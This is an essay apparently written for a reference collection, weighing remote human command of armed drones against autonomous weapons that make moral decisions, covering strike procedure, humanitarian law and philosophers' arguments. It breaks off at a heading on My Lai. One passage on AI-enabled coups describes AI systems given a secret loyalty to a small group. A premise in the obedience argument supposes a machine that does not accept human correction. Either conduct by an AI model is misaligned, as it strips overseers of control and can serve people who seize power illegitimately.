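# Arming Military Drones: Is Remote Human Command Safer than Machines That Make Moral Decisions?

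## Armed drones, autonomous weapons and the argument for obedience

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon. For most armed drones in service, a remote operator watches video from the aircraft and decides whether to attack. Many governments defend these drones on the ground that a human decides and the machine obeys. This defence rests on a more general claim, the obedience argument, that armed machines are safer when they follow human instructions than when they act on their own ethical judgements. Whether that is true depends a good deal on who gives the instructions and whose safety is being considered.

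### How a remote strike works

The Predator, a light propeller-driven drone first flown by the American company General Atomics in 1994, originally carried only cameras. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, commanders in Italy could see a Serbian tank on the Predator's video, but they had to guide the pilots of other aircraft to it by describing the surrounding terrain and buildings. The first remedy, in April 1999, was a laser designator, which let the drone mark targets for other aircraft. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) credits that step to Gen. Michael Ryan, the chief of staff of the US Air Force. On 21 June 2000 Gen. John Jumper, who headed the service's Air Combat Command, ordered a rapid-procurement office to arm the drone with the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that army helicopters already carried. FlightGlobal reported that in tests in Nevada in February 2001, the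 drone launched three Hellfires, two of them inert, at stationary tanks from 2,000 feet, and all three hit.

The first drone strike in combat came on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. Gen. Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, ordered it, and a crew in a control station in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia fired the missile. The crew had followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, who were only assumed to be Omar's bodyguards, even though the crew had live video and was acting on a general's order.

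Later missions kept much the same arrangement. A team near the war zone handles take-off and landing, while a crew in the United States, some 7,000 miles away, flies the mission. The military calls this "remote split operations", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The crew in the control station consists of a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, according to Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*. A satellite link sends the aircraft's camera and radar data to commanders elsewhere.

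When the drone supports troops on the ground, the chain also includes a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes from a position with those troops. Creech Air Force Base's *Cleared hot* describes how the controller confirms the target and clears the attack, the crew goes through its checklists, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The missile then homes in on a laser that the sensor operator holds on the target until impact, so a person is still guiding the weapon in its last seconds. The "distant human" of the official defence is therefore several people, and more than one of them could object.

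### Who selects the target

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose flight and weapon release are controlled by a person at a distance. The US military's term, "remotely operated platform", also covers ships and ground vehicles.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses almost the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure things such as heat, shape or speed, software or a simpler device compares the readings with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the attack. The user therefore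 does not know beforehand what the weapon will hit, or when and where. This process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon, whereas the American directive excludes mines.

Last-mile autonomy lies between the two. It is software that finishes an attack on a target a human has already designated, usually after the radio link has failed. It is attractive because jamming disables drones that need a continuous signal. Neither definition treats it as an autonomous weapon, because the ICRC requires more than "locking on" to a pre-defined target, and the American directive classes a weapon that homes in on a target an operator selected as only semi-autonomous. Outlook India reports that in June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that complete an engagement themselves after the operator picks an incoming attack drone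 and orders the engagement.

The boundary depends on how narrowly the human has chosen the target. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count. An operator who sends a drone to a place and leaves the software to find a target there has crossed that boundary, which is why a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 drew so much attention.

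A second vocabulary sorts weapons by the place of the human:

- **In the loop:** the weapon does not attack until a person acts.
- **On the loop:** the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** after activation, the weapon attacks without any human part in the process.

These labels are useful but imprecise. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within its area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it finds and engages its own targets, even though someone can switch it off. The American definition also counts such a gun as autonomous, with or without a supervisor. Outlook India notes that the three levels are not agreed legal categories. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the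 Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, observed that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy. It is safer to ask who selected the target and whether anyone could still have stopped the attack.

### A truck at a checkpoint

Suppose that a pickup truck drives towards an army checkpoint at dusk and does not slow down.

If a remotely piloted drone is overhead, its crew sees the truck on video and can talk to the soldiers at the checkpoint. The crew can zoom in, wait, or ask for clearance to fire, and the drone fires only if the pilot pulls the trigger.

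With last-mile autonomy, an operator looks at the same picture and marks the truck, and the software completes the attack after the link fails. A human chose this truck, but if the driver brakes and climbs out with his hands up four seconds before impact, the operator cannot call off the attack, and software built only to follow a truck will keep following it.

An autonomous weapon can strike the truck without anyone looking at it first. An officer switched the weapon on that afternoon with a target profile, such as vehicles of a certain size approaching above a certain speed, and the truck fits. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over runs a high risk of striking similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

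Machine moral decision-making here means that the machine itself judges whether an attack or an order is permissible, whereas recognition only establishes whether an object matches the profile. For the truck, the machine would weigh how strong the evidence of hostile intent is, who else may be on board, and whether a warning shot would be enough. It might hold fire even though the truck fits the profile, or even though the operator has ordered the strike. If its designers allowed it, it might also attack a truck that no operator had marked. Giving a machine the power to refuse an attack is very different from giving it the power to initiate one, but arguments about "ethical" machines often conflate the two.

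*Warfare* puts a weapon with something like moral agency in a class of its own, beyond the three loops, and adds that no such weapon exists yet. The ordinary autonomous weapon is, in a sense, perfectly obedient, because it attacks whatever fits the instructions that somebody gave it hours earlier. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch, although some proponents of autonomous weapons describe the system itself as making a "decision". Remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons therefore both follow human instructions, but they differ in how much the human knew about the particular target when giving them.

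### The rules that any attack must meet

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to all of these weapons. Four of its requirements come up repeatedly in the dispute.

The principle of *distinction* requires warring parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless, so a person's status can change within seconds. In case of doubt, the treaty known as Additional Protocol I requires the parties to presume that a person is a civilian.

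*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how many people died. It is hard to turn into code because there is no agreed way to weigh lives against military advantage.

*Precautions* require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. The ICRC concludes that advance instructions are not sufficient by themselves. This is the rule that matters for the driver with his hands up, and it depends on somebody watching who can still intervene.

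The *duty to refuse* requires a soldier to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person in the soldier's place would recognize as requiring an illegal act. The standard example is an order to shoot prisoners. A soldier who obeys such an order cannot later offer it as an excuse. The law expects much less when the illegality is less obvious, for example if a pilot cannot check the intelligence behind a target.

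All four duties fall on people. On the ICRC's reading, commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must first satisfy themselves that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. They cannot pass that assessment to the machine. The pilot and the sensor operator also each have a duty to refuse, which an obedient machine does not take on when it replaces them.

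### The obedience argument

Officials seldom set the argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A human judges better than a machine, in the particular context, whether an attack is permissible.
2. When an attack is wrongful, others can hold a human responsible for it, and they cannot hold a machine responsible.
3. People can correct an obedient machine: they can stop it, redirect it or change its instructions. A machine that acts on its own ethical judgement may not accept the correction.
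4. So command over the use of force should stay with a human, and the machine should carry out instructions.

The first premise compares people with machines, so evidence about machines alone cannot establish it. It also requires error rates for people, drawn from the record of strikes that humans commanded and from experiments on how people judge under orders or with a computer's recommendation. Machines must be tested on the same kinds of case. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) shows why evidence about both matters. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire at what proved to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

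Ramos concludes that humans must keep the decision, since a computer matches patterns and cannot infer what a child crouching at a roadside is doing. That may be right, but his own story is odd evidence for it, because the human got it wrong despite having the context, the training and several agreeing reports. Ramos grants that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. One incident also cannot show how often humans or machines misjudge. He limits his claim to close combat on the ground and allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

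The story supports the second premise better. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. The relevant evidence is law and military records of who investigated and whether anyone was held accountable for the result. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may still be responsible for what it does. *Warfare* accepts this but notes that blaming that person may seem unfair if the weapon does something unpredictable. When nobody can fairly be blamed, philosophers call it a responsibility gap. Even without such a gap, blame comes after the event, so it makes anyone safer only if the prospect of being blamed changes how people act beforehand.

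The evidence for the third premise comes from mathematical models of when a machine should defer to a human and from experiments that test whether machines let humans stop them. Correction also requires a working link and enough time. In the second version of the checkpoint case, an obedient weapon that nobody could correct killed the people in the truck. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves its supervisor very little time to intervene.

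The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. The first two give good reason to reject a machine that launches attacks nobody ordered. They give much less reason to reject a machine that can decline an attack but not start one, since a human must still judge each case and is still responsible for each attack. The case against that machine depends mainly on the third premise and on the military disadvantage of a weapon that holds fire when it should not.

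### Safer for whom

"Safer" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for another.

"Safer" can mean safer for civilians, so that fewer people die who should not have been targets, or safer for the operator's own side. Remote control clearly protects the crew, which Whittle describes as flying "from total safety on the other side of the globe". But the crew's safety doesn't show whether the people under the aircraft are safer. It might give the crew time to look twice, or it might make a strike easier to order, and only the record can show which.

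"Safer" can also mean safer against misuse of power, and obedience is least obviously a virtue in this sense. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of military robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." That is reassuring if the orders are lawful. The same problem appears in the American directive, which defines an "unintended engagement" as, roughly, force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The directive separately requires its users to follow the law of war, but a strike on villagers whom a commander meant to kill would not count as an unintended engagement, and a perfectly obedient machine would carry it out without malfunctioning.

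## The moral case for leaving the decision to a remote human

In *Moral Predators* (2010), a well-known defence of remote human command, Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued that armed forces have a duty to use remotely piloted drones, but only for attacks that are already justified. His argument therefore does not address the case of a commander who means to kill villagers. Strawser was writing within just war theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight.

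### The duty to spare the pilot

Strawser starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. Suppose that one person orders another to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, the person giving the order must choose a means that:

- does not violate the demands of justice;
- does not make the world worse;
- does not expose the subordinate to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in some way that safer means cannot.

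If an air force can hit the same target equally well from a cockpit or from a control station in Nevada, choosing the cockpit risks a pilot's life for nothing, so the air force has a duty to use the drone. Strawser adds the condition that protecting pilots must not interfere with their ability to act justly. Several objections to his view are arguments that drones do not meet this condition.

One such objection is that a pilot watching a screen will be worse at telling civilians from fighters, or will care less. *Review of Strawser’s "Moral Predators"* (2024), a post on a history blog, recounts his replies. A drone can fly lower than a manned aircraft, and its crew can study the target before firing and steer some missiles after launch. A pilot in no danger is less tempted to break the rules. The military can also record everything, so that "an entire team of officers and human rights lawyers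 could oversee" each lethal decision. The technology makes this oversight possible, but somebody still has to appoint the team and listen to it.

Another objection comes from the just war theorist Michael Walzer, who holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. In the Kosovo war, for example, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody, according to Olsthoorn, and the military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. A drone largely removes this trade-off because it can fly low without endangering anyone on its own side. Insisting on manned aircraft to prove the crew's courage might therefore put both the crew and the people below in more danger.

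This seems right for a mission that would go ahead anyway. But Olsthoorn also points out that states use drones where manned aircraft are not an option, for instance for targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. A drone strike puts more civilians at risk than no strike at all. The principle of unnecessary risk cannot justify such a strike, because it applies only to attacks already shown to be justified.

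Another objection is that people living under drones regard them as cowardly. "So be it", Strawser replies, though he concedes that states should not use drones if studies show that they make it harder to win over the population. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers. He had reason to exaggerate, but if he was roughly right, some strikes would violate the requirement not to make the world worse.

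None of this favours a human over a machine. Strawser's principle compares two places to put the same pilot, and an autonomous weapon protects the pilot at least as well as a remotely piloted one does. According to the blog review, critics had argued that drones are impermissible because they will lead to "independent autonomous weapons", which are also impermissible. Strawser answers that drones need not lead to such weapons, and he recommends that Western nations ban the development of autonomous weapons while continuing to use drones. This answers the critics, but it does not explain why autonomous weapons are impermissible.

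The principle gives only a partial answer. A pilot in Nevada is already out of danger, so replacing that pilot with software would save hardly any lives on the pilot's side, and the principle does not require it. But if a crew had to work within range of enemy guns to keep its radio link, software would save the crew's lives, and the principle would favour using it unless handing the decision to a machine is unjust in itself. Strawser's exclusion of autonomous weapons therefore needs a separate argument that handing over the decision is unjust.

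### Blame for a death that nobody chose

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers who might be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed people it should not have killed.

The programmer is to blame if she was careless or hid a known fault. But if she warned the military that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, and the military bought it anyway, it is hard to blame her for its mistakes. The more the weapon learns after she delivers it, the less of its behaviour she could have predicted.

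The commander sent the weapon into action, but he did not choose the target and could not have known which one the weapon would choose. Sparrow thinks that if the weapon really is making its own choices, it is unfair to hold the commander responsible for them.

The machine is the only remaining candidate for responsibility, but it cannot suffer, so punishing or blaming it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible and that using such weapons is therefore unethical.

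Defenders of autonomous weapons usually dispute the claim that the commander cannot be blamed for what the weapon does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that he meets both of the usual conditions for blame. He had control, because he could have left the weapon switched off, and foresight, because he knew it would operate by itself and might make errors.

This reply works well against a careless commander, who knows that releasing a poorly tested weapon over a crowded town will probably kill the wrong people. Not knowing which ones is hardly an excuse. The reply works less well for a careful commander, since foreseeing that a weapon will sometimes err is different from foreseeing a particular error. But an artillery officer is in the same position when a shell goes astray because of a fault that no inspection would have found. People call that an accident and do not conclude that artillery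 is immoral. An autonomous weapon therefore leaves no wider a gap in responsibility than artillery does, provided that the commander has a good idea of how often the weapon errs. The gap is wider if nobody knows the error rate, for instance because the weapon has kept learning or has met conditions its testers never tried.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further and deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They ask instead whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly among the people a war endangers, and argue that some autonomous weapons will do so. They accept Sparrow's starting point, that just war theory does not let the number of lives saved override one person's rights, but reach the opposite conclusion.

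Sparrow later narrowed his claim. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he acknowledges that the argument about responsibility has been controversial and suspects that it depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. He writes that at least some of the weapons then in early development seemed likely to have no agency at all, and arguably just transmit the intentions of whoever commands their use. The commander remains responsible for what such weapons do. A responsibility gap could arise only if machines come to make choices in a richer sense, which is roughly what machine moral decision-making would involve.

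Keeping a human in the chain also does not guarantee that someone can fairly be blamed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses the phrase "cooked apple" for an otherwise sane and competent soldier whose role in a complex system has shrunk so far that he no longer understands the situation or can act on his own judgement. He may be blamed when things go wrong, but he does not deserve it. A drone pilot who fires on intelligence he cannot check is in a similar position. The obedience argument's second premise, that others can hold a human responsible for a wrongful attack, therefore requires a human who understands the situation and can act on his own judgement.

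### Arkin's case for the machine

Even if someone is always responsible for a wrongful death, blaming them does not undo it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked on autonomous weapons, asks the more practical question of whether machines or soldiers would wrongly kill fewer people. Sparrow sets out Arkin's reasons for expecting machines to do better. A robot need not protect itself, so its designers can make it take greater risks to be sure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, which often lead people to act unlawfully. It need not share the biases that distort human decisions. It will also have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

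The truck at the checkpoint shows how strong this case is. A frightened nineteen-year-old soldier who thinks the truck may be carrying a bomb has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and he may die if he waits too long. Soldiers kill families at checkpoints by mistake largely because they reasonably want to survive. A robot has no such wish, so it can wait until the truck reaches it. Nobody dies if there is no bomb, and the army loses a robot if there is one.

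Arkin's choice of standard matters as much as these advantages. He claims that a machine could someday behave better than soldiers actually do, not that it would be perfect, and he cites the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq to show how low that standard is. Even Sparrow, who wants autonomous weapons banned, says Arkin has argued persuasively that people behave badly in war.

But the case for the machine is weaker against a remote crew than against a soldier at a checkpoint. Like the machine, the crew has no need to protect itself. Olsthoorn suggests that drone pilots, far from the battlefield, may also feel less frustration, peer pressure and desire for revenge. A crew can use any sensor that a machine can, as long as the link carries the data. Arkin's remaining arguments against remote command are mainly that a machine is faster, less biased and doesn't get tired. Those are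 real advantages. Flying a drone is extremely boring most of the time, as Sparrow notes, and tired pilots cause accidents. Still, the checkpoint example is persuasive largely because the soldier is in danger, and Strawser's drones already remove the human from danger.

### Why a better average may not be enough

Arkin's critics reply that machines are nowhere near the standard he describes, and Sparrow lists many difficulties. A weapon meant to target armed men must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It must also allow for the many places where men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and for children climbing on old tanks in playgrounds. A badly wounded soldier lying alone is not a lawful target, but he may look exactly like one lying in ambush.

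Proportionality is harder still to judge, because how many civilian deaths an attack may risk depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means are available, and whether another chance will come. Sparrow finds it difficult to imagine a computer judging these things without human-level general intelligence. That was a reasonable forecast in 2016, but tests of current systems are better evidence of what computers can judge.

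Sparrow also accepts that the difficulties are smaller in some settings. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilians, and tanks, warships and air defences have distinctive shapes and signatures. He accepts that machines might be more reliable than people inside a carefully drawn "kill box", an area in which almost everything is a military object. He still worries about how a machine there would treat a crippled ship that no longer poses a threat. The first premise of the obedience argument, that humans judge better, is therefore much more plausible in a town than in anti-submarine warfare.

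Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to make a weapon comply with moral and legal requirements. Sparrow objects that this treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear ranking for when they conflict, which philosophers have never produced. He writes that their theories are sketches of intuitions that are complicated and depend heavily on context. Even distinguishing murder from lawful killing requires understanding ideas such as intention, rights and legitimacy.

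In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser supply some of the argument missing from Strawser's earlier paper. They contend that moral judgement cannot be written down as a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. They add that even a machine that always reached the right answer would not be acting for the right reasons.

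The claim about rules is persuasive for machines whose programmers write every rule by hand, but less clearly so for machines that learn from many examples, as people partly do. Such a machine might judge well even if no one could state the rules it follows. But a commander would then find it harder to predict what it will do, which brings back the worry about responsibility. A machine could also be given only the job of refusing doubtful attacks. Crude rules, such as never firing when a child is in view, would be enough for that, because a needless refusal loses a military opportunity but does not directly kill a bystander.

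Another option is for the machine to consult a human whenever it is unsure. Sparrow thinks this fails because recognising that a moral question is hard takes the same ability as answering it. That seems too strong. A junior nurse can often tell that a patient needs a doctor without knowing what the doctor will do, and a machine could call for help whenever it detects an unarmed person near the target. His objection does apply when the machine mistakes a hard case for an ordinary one. He is also right that a weapon that must consult a human loses its advantage in speed and is no use where the enemy has jammed the link.

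One moral objection to letting machines decide is that they do not act for the right reasons. Suppose two drone pilots each hold fire on a truck, one because she has seen children in the back and the other because he is about to go off shift and does not want to fill in the forms. We think better of the first pilot, but the children survive in both cases, and they would also survive if a machine held fire because a number fell below a threshold. Under the law of armed conflict, whether an attack is lawful depends mostly on what the attacker did and could have foreseen, not on whether his motives were admirable. Reasons do matter to safety, though, because they help predict what someone will do next time. The second pilot may well fire tomorrow at the start of his shift. For safety, then, the question is whether a machine that behaves well in familiar cases will also behave well in strange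 ones, and testers can at least begin to answer it.

Sparrow's most direct reply to Arkin is that average human conduct is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We expect perfect compliance from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they are free to comply. If we justify sending a machine that will predictably attack some civilians by saying that soldiers would attack more, we assume that only the number of civilians attacked matters.

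The example is good, but it concerns deaths from deliberate or negligent wrongdoing. Choosing the weapon least likely to kill civilians looks more like the opposite of negligence. The duty to take precautions also favors that weapon, and it would be odd to tell a victim's family that the army had used the more dangerous one because a human was operating it. Sparrow's standard gives a good reason not to celebrate the two deaths the machine causes, but a much weaker reason to prefer the three the soldier causes, if somebody is going to attack anyway and the figures are sound.

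Some defenders of drone attacks appeal to what civilians want. The historian Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone attacks to operations by the Pakistani army, which are far more destructive. Sparrow answers that this is not real consent, because the civilians face a threat either way and did nothing to bring it on themselves. He is surely right that their preference does not justify the attacks, but it may still be relevant to the choice between two ways of carrying them out. Williams reports a preference for remotely piloted drones, so it cannot be evidence that anyone wants to live under autonomous ones.

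### Respect for the people a weapon kills

The objections so far would weaken if machines became reliable enough, but the dignity objection would not, because it concerns how a person dies rather than how often the weapon makes mistakes.

This moral case comes from an argument by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which Sparrow uses to explain why soldiers must treat even their enemies in certain ways. Nagel wrote that whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who spares a civilian recognises her right not to be attacked. Even killing an enemy fighter can involve a relationship between two people, in which one considers what makes the other a legitimate target. If a machine chooses the target, nobody seems to have decided whether that particular person should live or die.

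Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), turns the concern into requirements for a legitimate decision to kill. In the passage Devitt quotes, he asks for a human decision-maker who has enough time to deliberate, has suitable training and information, and can be held accountable by others. These requirements are demanding for remotely piloted drones too, since a pilot who has ten seconds and a blurred picture does not meet them.

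Sparrow identifies a serious problem with the simple version of the objection. Unless the machine is a moral agent, it is more natural to see it as a tool, so the relationship is between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who those people are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and someone who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill. Many people are uneasy about these weapons too, but just war theory has not clearly rejected all of them, so anonymity alone is not enough reason to reject autonomous weapons.

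Sparrow tries to defend the objection that killing by robot is disrespectful by appealing to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is still a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on whether people in a society think it does. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill. He reads this as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful, and concludes that this belief is enough to justify a treaty banning such weapons as evil in themselves.

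Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that people find autonomous weapons repugnant at least partly because the weapons violate a "martial contract" between human combatants. This would explain why it matters to a soldier whether a person or a machine kills him, even if the missile is the same. The explanation applies less well to civilians, who are not parties to that contract.

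Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics might like. Conventions can change, and people may stop being shocked by a weapon once they are used to it. The argument is also difficult to use in favour of remote human command, because many people find remotely piloted drones disrespectful too. The military ethicist George Lucas, whom Olsthoorn quotes, observed that killing at no risk to the killer seems "grotesquely unfair" and "morally repugnant" to many people. If public revulsion decides what respect requires, killing by a drone pilot in Nevada may also be disrespectful, at least in the places where the missiles land.

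The dignity objection also gives little support to the claim that obedient machines are *safer*. Someone who accepts it should prefer a human decision even if the human makes more mistakes. Sparrow holds something close to this position, which is coherent. But a government that defends armed drones by claiming that human control protects civilians is making a different argument, which requires evidence about civilian deaths.

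### Making the moral decision in advance

Perhaps a human can make the moral decision without being present when the weapon fires. Commanders already do this to some extent when they write rules of engagement. Devitt proposes a more thorough version, the advance control directive. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients specify how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves.

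Some weapons are hard for a person to supervise in real time. Missile defences and cyber weapons act too fast to follow, a swarm does too many things at once, and an underwater vehicle on a long patrol does so little, so slowly, that its supervisor's attention drifts. Devitt suggests that commanders make the difficult decisions beforehand, in simulations that slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones. The commander would work through many scenarios with a team that includes lawyers, engineers and operational experts, then sign a document that describes the weapon, where and in what conditions it may operate, the missions it may perform, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. The weapon would act within those limits and keep a record for later review.

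The signature carries responsibility only if the commander is free from coercion, is capable of the task, and understands the likely consequences. An officer who received only part of the relevant information has not really made the decision, just as a patient misled by doctors has not really consented. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is ever justified, it ought to have a directive that explains the justification and lets others examine it. She does not endorse any particular weapon.

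Asaro's requirements help to show that deciding in advance has the advantage of allowing more deliberation. An officer who spends three weeks in simulations has far more time to think than a pilot who must decide before a truck reaches a checkpoint. The officer's decision can therefore be more thoughtful, but it may also be less well informed, because the officer is thinking about trucks in general rather than a particular truck.

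The medical evidence gives little reason to think that good planning makes up for that. Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations with doctors do not cover what happens. She hopes that machines will be easier to plan for than human bodies, because designers can restrict what a machine does, and a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But detailed plans can also fail in war. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed plan in phases nearly led British forces to disaster. Devitt counts it as a merit that a machine will keep to its directive, but such a machine cannot abandon a plan that has stopped making sense, as soldiers can.

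The medical comparison fails in two other ways. Unlike a patient, who makes a directive about her own body, a commander makes one about the bodies of strangers. Devitt responds to a related worry by noting that commanders do run risks, including lasting guilt over what their systems do, but these are hardly the same as the risks to the person in the truck. Also, when doctors use a care directive, someone at the bedside, often a relative, interprets the patient's wishes in light of what has happened since, but nobody does this for the weapon.

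A workable test of whether a directive still counts as human command is whether it leaves any moral decision to the machine. Suppose an officer authorises a torpedo to disable one identified warship, in a particular stretch of sea, before midnight. Recognising the ship may be difficult, but the officer has made every moral decision, so it makes sense to say that the officer commands the attack. Now suppose the directive permits attacks on hostile vehicles near a checkpoint unless the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The officer has written down the legal rule but left the machine to decide whether the harm from a particular attack would be excessive, which is the moral question. An officer who signs that directive is responsible for trusting the machine with that judgement.

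Devitt's scheme has the weapon compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, and much of the difficulty lies in that comparison. She gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how well the object fits a model, but the object may be a cardboard cut-out that the enemy built to fool the sensor. If the match is wrong, the weapon applies a careful human decision to a situation that no human considered.

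Reusable directives and long missions could also turn command into a formality. Devitt expects armed forces to build up libraries of directives that they can update and reuse. This would save a great deal of work, but officers may barely read a familiar directive before signing it. An officer who launches a weapon for twenty minutes over an empty sea can reasonably claim to know what it will meet. But if the weapon spends a month near a port, with fishing boats coming and going, the officer knows little more about its next target than the programmer did.

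## Unlawful orders and the value of being able to refuse

Strawser's pilot and Devitt's officer both want to fight lawfully, so the arguments about them mostly concern mistakes. But some commanders intend to kill people whom the law protects, and better sensors or a more reliable radio link only make that crime easier for them. An obedient weapon would carry out these commanders' orders too, which is the most serious objection to the claim that obedience makes armed machines safe.

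### Why a ruler needs willing soldiers

A ruler who wants to shoot demonstrators needs people to do it, and they may refuse. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the advocacy group wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, calls such weapons perfect tools of repression for this reason. Even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people. Robots would not identify with the victims and would have to follow the order, however inhumane.

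In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) similarly warned the UN Human Rights Council that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise the population at large. He cited an observation by Armin Krishnan, who had written a book on killer robots, that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. An elected government with restless generals might well want an army that cannot mutiny, but that army would be just as obedient to someone who had seized command of it.

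Refusing orders has sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In 1989, Maj. Gen. Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers.

Large numbers of soldiers are therefore not much of a safeguard by themselves. If each soldier has a one in twenty chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, whatever the others do, about ninety-five out of a hundred will shoot, which is more than enough for a massacre. A ruler has more reason to fear that refusals will spread, because soldiers watch each other. An officer who is unsure of his men may prefer not to give the order at all. Experiments on obedience give little support to the much stronger claim, which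 Human Rights Watch quotes from Krishnan, that most people would rather die than kill somebody, and armies would be very hard to run if it were true. But doubt about the troops can deter a ruler even if most of them would obey, and obedient machines remove that doubt.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument beyond soldiers. Someone who seizes power also needs officials to run the ministries and technicians to keep the networks going, and advanced AI might replace them too. The paper describes several ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could openly make the new systems loyal to himself, someone who helps build them could give them a secret loyalty that would be hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for their own use. The group would not need to control every weapon in the country,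 since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the forecast concerns systems more capable than those now in military service. Replacing soldiers would require much less capable AI, however, because a weapon does not need to be intelligent to obey orders.

A remotely piloted drone keeps some of the human check, since any of the three people in its control station can object. If each has a one in twenty chance of refusing, the chance that at least one does is about one in seven. For a single attack, that is a better safeguard than the hundred soldiers, because one refusal can stop the strike. But the ruler needs only three willing people and can replace a crew that refuses. With an autonomous weapon, one willing officer may be enough for hundreds of attacks.

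The objection therefore counts more heavily against autonomous weapons than against remotely piloted ones. It also exposes a gap in the official defence of armed drones, which is that a human decides and the machine obeys. This is reassuring only if there are enough people between the ruler and the weapon who might refuse, but it would still be true if there were only one.

### What Hugh Thompson did at My Lai

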